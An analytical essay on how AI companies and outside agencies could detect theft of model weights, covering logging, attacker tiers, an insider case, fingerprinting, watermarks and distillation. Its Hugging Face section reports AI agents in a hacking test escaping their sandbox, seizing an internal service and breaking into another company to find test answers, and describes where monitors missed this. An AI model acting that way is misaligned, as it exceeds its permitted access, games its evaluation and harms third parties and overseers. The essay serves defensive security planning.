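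An AI company should keep records of how much data its computers send for much longer than 180 days. A record that one computer sent another 40 GB takes up almost no space. If the company discovers an intruder after a year, these records may be the only way to tell whether a complete model was taken. They won't prove what was in a transfer, as RUAG's investigators found, but a total of 5 GB would rule out a copy of a 1 TB file.

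Logs can also stop without anyone noticing. For 11 months, Anthropic ran its models for outside data workers without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of what they would have flagged. These records did not cover access to model weights, but a similar mistake in logs that do could leave a theft unrecorded.

### Which attackers the companies prepare for

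Anthropic designed the protections it announced in 2025 to stop thieves who don't work for states. According to the blog's summary, the 2026 version covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, but excludes skilled insiders and state attackers who combine previously unknown flaws. The intruders at Mitsubishi Electric and MITRE both used flaws that were not yet public, so attacks like theirs could well fall outside what Anthropic promises to stop. Anthropic acknowledges this and believes no other frontier AI developer meets the higher standard either.

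It also predicts that the problem will get harder, because attackers can use better AI models and defenses may not improve as fast. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as companies make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through ordinary access.

RAND grades protection for weights on a five-level scale, with each level matched to a more capable class of attacker. In RAND's 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a similar scale for know-how. They don't recommend the top level for every company. A company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how, for example, if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

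RAND's level 3 measures for know-how include programs to catch disloyal employees, networks divided into separate parts, and checks on suppliers. Levels 4 and 5 can involve isolated buildings, government-style vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel, and a company may need a government's help to reach them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that might eventually need these levels to start planning the slowest parts now. This is good advice for weights too, because a company can tighten an egress cap in a day but may need years to build a secure facility.

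### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents escaped their test environment and went looking for the answers to the test. The case is useful here because it is recent, both companies have published what they noticed, and both have more AI expertise than any defense contractor. However, the agents were not working for a state or looking for weights.

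The table combines OpenAI's technical report with OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response don't learn how significant this is |
| June 27 | OpenAI's monitoring flags a machine probing its research network | Staff trace it to the test and advise that they don't need to stop it |
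| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of an internal software service | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control, rebuild the service and resume testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intruder | OpenAI asks the next day whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI investigates and stops the tests |
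| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |

Hugging Face was much quicker. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints a timeline in which the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday, July 11, and took their last recorded action on the afternoon of Monday, July 13. By then the security team had cut off network access, so the dwell time was at most 58 hours. At 100 GB a day, an intruder could have copied about 240 GB in that time, roughly a quarter of a 1 TB model.

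Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting several of them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that, according to the company's later timeline, several security tools had produced signals, but nobody had raised their priority enough to see the whole attack while it was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

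The records settled some questions about the damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI reported that the agents had also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. Hugging Face used records of network traffic to rule out bulk copying from an internal database, and an AI company would want to be able to do the same for its weights.

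But Hugging Face was also lucky that its intruder left so much evidence. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions, largely from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from an outside machine they had been using. State hackers have often deleted such evidence, so they would probably have left less.

OpenAI had more warnings and took longer to act on them. Its staff first saw part of the problem almost eight weeks before the alert on July 19, and on July 5 they found that someone had taken over an internal service. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals. Each explanation may have seemed reasonable at the time, because a test of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. The same confusion could help a spy inside an AI company.

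The agents had regained access to the internet on July 8, 11 days before the alert. In the copying example, a thief who can move 100 GB a day needs only ten days to copy the weights. The agents' route out, through a service meant for downloading software, may have carried far less than that, but a company facing a thief that fast would have little time to work out what an ambiguous alert means.

OpenAI now also monitors many of its tests with an AI system that reads the models' reasoning as they write it. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so the incident is not a fair test of it. The method also requires access to the intruder's reasoning, which OpenAI had because the intruder was its own model. It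 would not have the same access if the intruder were a foreign intelligence service.

The new rules for responding to alerts would apply more widely. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, but that is a small loss compared with losing a model. An unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry 1 TB in about 13 minutes, however, so 30 minutes is fast enough only if something else slows the thief down.

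## Who outside an AI company could notice that its weights were stolen

If an AI company doesn't notice that its weights were copied, an outsider may still find the files on a foreign server or notice that someone else's model behaves suspiciously like the original. Defense contractors have learned of thefts in similar ways, but some of these discoveries depend on habits that a careful thief could drop.

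### What an intelligence agency would have to recognize

An agency that watches a command server can see how much data arrives and where it comes from. In the Australian case, the partner passed on little more than 8 GB of encrypted data and the identity of the machine that had apparently sent it. For an AI company, the sender's address would matter most. If a machine that stores weights sends hundreds of gigabytes to an unfamiliar server abroad, the agency has a reason to alert the company even if it can't read the files. But the agency would have to know what the machine is for, and a thief can route the data through someone else's computer to hide where it came from.

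If the thief leaves the files unencrypted, the agency can check them against a hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. The company could give the agency hashes of its weights in advance without handing over the weights. But *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that a hash stops matching after any change to the weights. A hash would identify an untouched copy on a collection server, but not a model that the thief had trained further.

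A spy inside the thief's government might never see the files, and might hear only that a laboratory has obtained a foreign model, not when or how. Much like RUAG, the company would then know that something was probably wrong but not where to look.

An agency might also reasonably decide not to pass on such a report once the thief has a complete copy. A warning then does much less good, because it can no longer stop the theft, and it could still expose the spy.

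If a foreign intelligence service saw the theft first, it would probably tell an American agency, which would normally leave it to the FBI to notify the company. The FBI would need a contact there who knows where every copy of the weights is and can cut connections at any hour. If the copying takes only ten days, a warning that takes a week to reach the right person is nearly useless.

### Why another victim may not help

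Investigators usually discover further breaches by looking for tools the hackers have used before, but a state that wants one company's weights badly enough may build new tools for that theft alone.

The thief may still have to break into a second organization, such as a cloud provider that also stores the AI company's weights. The break-in could leave evidence there, but the provider would have to recognize that the intruder was after the AI company and not another customer.

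In February 2026, Google's threat analysts reported that they had not seen any APT attack frontier models or generative AI products directly, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (2026). The analysts can see a great deal of activity on Google's own systems and through Mandiant's clients, but they would be most likely to miss an intruder using new tools.

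### How Trenchant learned that its hacking tools were for sale

Trenchant, a unit of the American contractor L3Harris, develops software for breaking into phones and computers and sells it only to the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an executive there, stole at least eight components of this software between April 2022 and August 2025, according to *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. He sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government.

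Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that the FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) notes that the court document setting out the facts of Williams's crime gives the same month but doesn't identify who told the company. How the FBI found the code is not public.

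Trenchant confirmed that a broker outside the United States was selling a component of one of its products. It then put Williams, who had just become general manager, in charge of the internal investigation. The investigation concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network, but it found that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet. Trenchant later fired a developer, who denied taking anything.

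Williams had copied the code from a network with no internet connection onto a portable hard drive. He could also see all the activity logs on that network. In June 2025, eight months after the warning, he signed another sale for $500,000. The FBI confronted him on August 6.

Trenchant learned of the theft about 30 months after Williams's first contact with the broker, and it took another ten months to expose him as the thief. An AI company should therefore send any warning about its weights to at least two people, and have someone without access to the weights lead the investigation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about protecting know-how rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

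Williams removed details that identified him or his employer before sending the code, but he still recognized code he had written when a South Korean broker was using it. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had at least partly developed Coruna, a leaked iPhone hacking tool. The idea that Coruna leaked through Williams is only speculation. Both examples suggest that people can recognize their own work without a label on it.

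The theft of the Trenchant tools was discovered because someone was reselling them. A broker earns more by selling to more buyers, but each buyer gives the FBI another chance to hear about the sales. A state that steals weights for its own use has no reason to offer them to anyone.

### Testing a suspect model

If the thief releases the model or sells access to it, the company can look for evidence that the model came from the stolen weights. *Model fingerprinting* compares a suspect model with the original to find shared features that independent training would not reproduce. A "white-box" test examines the suspect model's weights, while a "black-box" test relies only on its answers to questions. White-box tests are more reliable because weights are stable, while answers vary from one attempt to the next, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

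Thakur and Khoury's white-box test uses the structure of a language model, which is a stack of similar blocks. Each block has a matrix of weights, W_in, that transforms the data, and another, W_out, that transforms the result back. Multiplying them gives one matrix per block, M = W_out × W_in.

Training gives every model's M a component that resembles the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Unrelated models share this component, so the test removes it:

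R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the numbers on M's diagonal, and d is the number of rows. The test then measures how closely the two models' R matrices point in the same direction and averages the result over all blocks. Related models score near 1 and unrelated ones near 0.

Thakur and Khoury tried this on small language models with about 30 million weights. All 21 related pairs scored higher than all 24 unrelated pairs. Some of the related models had further training, and the researchers had removed up to 70 percent of the weights from others. The test also correctly identified which three of ten public models built like Meta's LLaMA-2 were descended from it.

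The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The tester sets the threshold at the highest score among n independently trained models of the same shape, which limits the chance of a false match to 1 / (n + 1). With seven such models, the limit is 12.5 percent. A 1 percent limit would require 99, and nobody trains that many frontier models of the same shape. Still, a score near 1 would be very hard to explain by chance if every unrelated model scored near 0. A thief can avoid the test by changing the number of blocks, because the test only compares models with matching dimensions.

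A thief may also train the stolen model on new material. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a fingerprint that comes from the random numbers a model starts with. The fingerprint still identified the original model after further training on either children's stories or computer code. Several older methods failed this test because they mostly detected similar training text. For a descendant of Llama-2 trained on another 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), the probability of such a strong match arising by chance was about 1 in 10^41. But that is very little training, and a state could do far more.

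In a black-box test, the company finds questions that its model answers in an unusual way, or trains the model to answer some that way, then asks the suspect model the same questions. These unusual answers are called fingerprints. A thief controls the computers running the stolen model and can block questions that look like a test. Researchers have mostly checked whether fingerprints survive ordinary retraining or new instructions to the model, and have rarely tested them against a hostile operator, according to *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025). Success rates from tests without a hostile operator therefore probably overstate how often a company would catch a thief.

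None of this works if the thief runs the model on computers that outsiders can't query. A state could use it there to find software flaws or analyze intelligence. It could also study the weights to learn some of the techniques behind them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, and use those techniques in its own model. Military purchases sometimes leave public records. The Jamestown Foundation, a research organization, found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). But DeepSeek publishes its models, so buyers have no reason to hide the name, whereas a contract for a stolen model would be unlikely to say where the weights came from.

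### When the likeness comes from the answers

Two models can also resemble each other because one learned from the other's answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a "student" model on the replies. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI forbid rivals from using their models this way.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. If every reply had been 1,000 words long, the text would have totaled about 96 GB. It would have left as ordinary customer traffic, so a cap on unusual transfers would not have stopped it. When Anthropic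 banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Microsoft, an outsider, had seen some of the activity OpenAI described much earlier. In 2024, its researchers noticed people allegedly connected to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other programs query its models.

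In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI followed with a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew about this.

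Part of the warning can't be right as written. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have mixed later activity with earlier training. The general accusation still fits what the companies reported, but the error is a reason to be careful with the details.

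These distillation campaigns make it harder to recognize stolen weights. If a Chinese model shares Claude's habits and unusual mistakes, distillation is now the obvious explanation, so a thief who had copied the weights could go unnoticed. A thief could also distill the stolen model into a new one and publish only the new one. Thakur and Khoury's test would then correctly find that the two models' weights are unrelated, even though the theft had made the new model possible.

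Watermarks can help separate the two explanations. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern that a company puts into its model's text using a secret key. Other models trained on that text can pick up the pattern. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) presents a black-box test that compares a suspect model's text with text written under the real key and under decoy keys. If the suspect learned from the watermarked model, its text should most closely match the text written under the real key.

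They tried the test on 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, it caught 79 percent of students under one watermark setting and 45 percent under the hardest, compared with 29 percent and 1.3 percent for the best earlier method. The test still worked after a student was compressed or trained further by reinforcement learning. Continued training on unmarked text weakened it, although someone with the student's weights could still find the pattern easily. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

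A thief who runs stolen weights without the key would produce text that lacks this kind of watermark. A match is therefore evidence of distillation, but finding no watermark doesn't help clear someone suspected of stealing the weights.

A company can also build a watermark into the weights, so that the model leaves it in everything it writes. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether such a mark would survive if a thief distilled the stolen model into a new "student" model. The detector flagged about 80 percent of the students' texts, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 percent of texts from students of an unmarked model. A single flagged text proves little, but a sample of 100 would be enough to tell the two kinds of student apart.

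| Evidence | Stolen weights, run directly | Student trained on the original's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar answers and habits | Yes | Yes |
| Kinship between the weights | Yes | No |
| Watermark added with a key as the company's servers write | No, unless the thief also took the key | Often |
| Watermark built into the weights | Yes | Often |

Even a built-in watermark can't show whether a student model learned from a stolen copy or through a fraudulent account, because the output carries the same mark in both cases. A company could instead put one mark in the weights that serve customers and a different one in the copies it keeps in storage. Finding the storage mark in a student model would then be evidence of theft.

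Any of these tests can flag an innocent developer's model. If a company screened 2,000 unrelated public models with a test that gives one false alarm per thousand, it should expect two false matches, so it would need a second kind of evidence before naming anyone. The American government can restrict trade with a foreign company on a fairly low standard of proof, so a false match could do real damage.

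### Who can warn an AI company in 2026

The FBI can warn an AI company about an intruder, as it does other American victims, and AI companies can also read the agencies' public advisories.

An AI company that supplies software to the Pentagon may also qualify for the help that DC3 and the NSA give defense contractors. These services can help it find ordinary intruders, but the indicators they provide would be of little use against a group with new tools.

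In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how AI companies can voluntarily exchange information about attacks with the agency through a partnership called the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed a separate center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, for sharing information about threats to AI.

More recent plans focus on distillation. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) described a government commitment to counter it but doubted that this would frighten Chinese laboratories. OpenAI has suggested intelligence sharing as one way the government could help. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI urged AI companies to set up a system for comparing suspicious activity across model developers, cloud providers and the services that resell access.

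Comparing customer accounts between companies would help against distillation, which is done through those accounts. It would probably help less against an intruder who takes over an employee's account and copies the weights from inside. To catch that intruder, the companies would also have to share details of intrusions, which they would likely find more embarrassing.

### The case for closer ties, and the objections

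An agency may find a stolen file on a thief's server but be unable to identify it without the AI company's original, and the company can't see the server. The two could prepare by exchanging file hashes and agreeing on contacts in advance. Company employees with security clearances could receive a classified warning directly, without waiting for an unclassified version. If a theft takes ten days, these preparations could determine whether the warning arrives in time.

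Secrecy limits how much this would achieve, because a cleared employee who learns of an intrusion may not be allowed to tell the engineers who have to find it. The company would also have to trust the agency with sensitive information. Hashes reveal almost nothing, but a thief who obtained a list of the questions that identify a model could block those questions.

Companies may also worry about liability. If a company receives a vague warning and finds nothing, customers or shareholders could later ask why it didn't do more, so its lawyers might prefer fewer warnings. Under a Pentagon rule, an incident report is not by itself evidence of poor security. A similar rule for AI companies would remove some of this worry, but it shouldn't protect a company that ignored a specific and credible tip.

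Another objection is that companies would come to depend on the government. In the Senate inquiry, the FBI knew of only about half of the successful APT intrusions at transport contractors, and NSA signatures added very little for the best-defended contractors in the 2011 pilot. A company would therefore be making a mistake if it spent less on its own monitoring because it expected the government to warn it. Companies have good reason not to rely on warnings, but that is a weak argument against receiving them, since a limit on outgoing data works the same whether or not the FBI calls.

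Uneven access to government warnings seems harder to solve. The largest American developers can afford staff with security clearances and already have contacts in Washington. A startup probably has neither, and American agencies may be reluctant to brief a foreign developer. Warning only some competitors early would also give them a commercial advantage. A thief could then target the least informed holder of the weights, such as a small contractor with a copy for testing. Agencies could reduce this problem by offering the same unclassified warnings to every organization that holds a copy, but they would first have to know which organizations those are.
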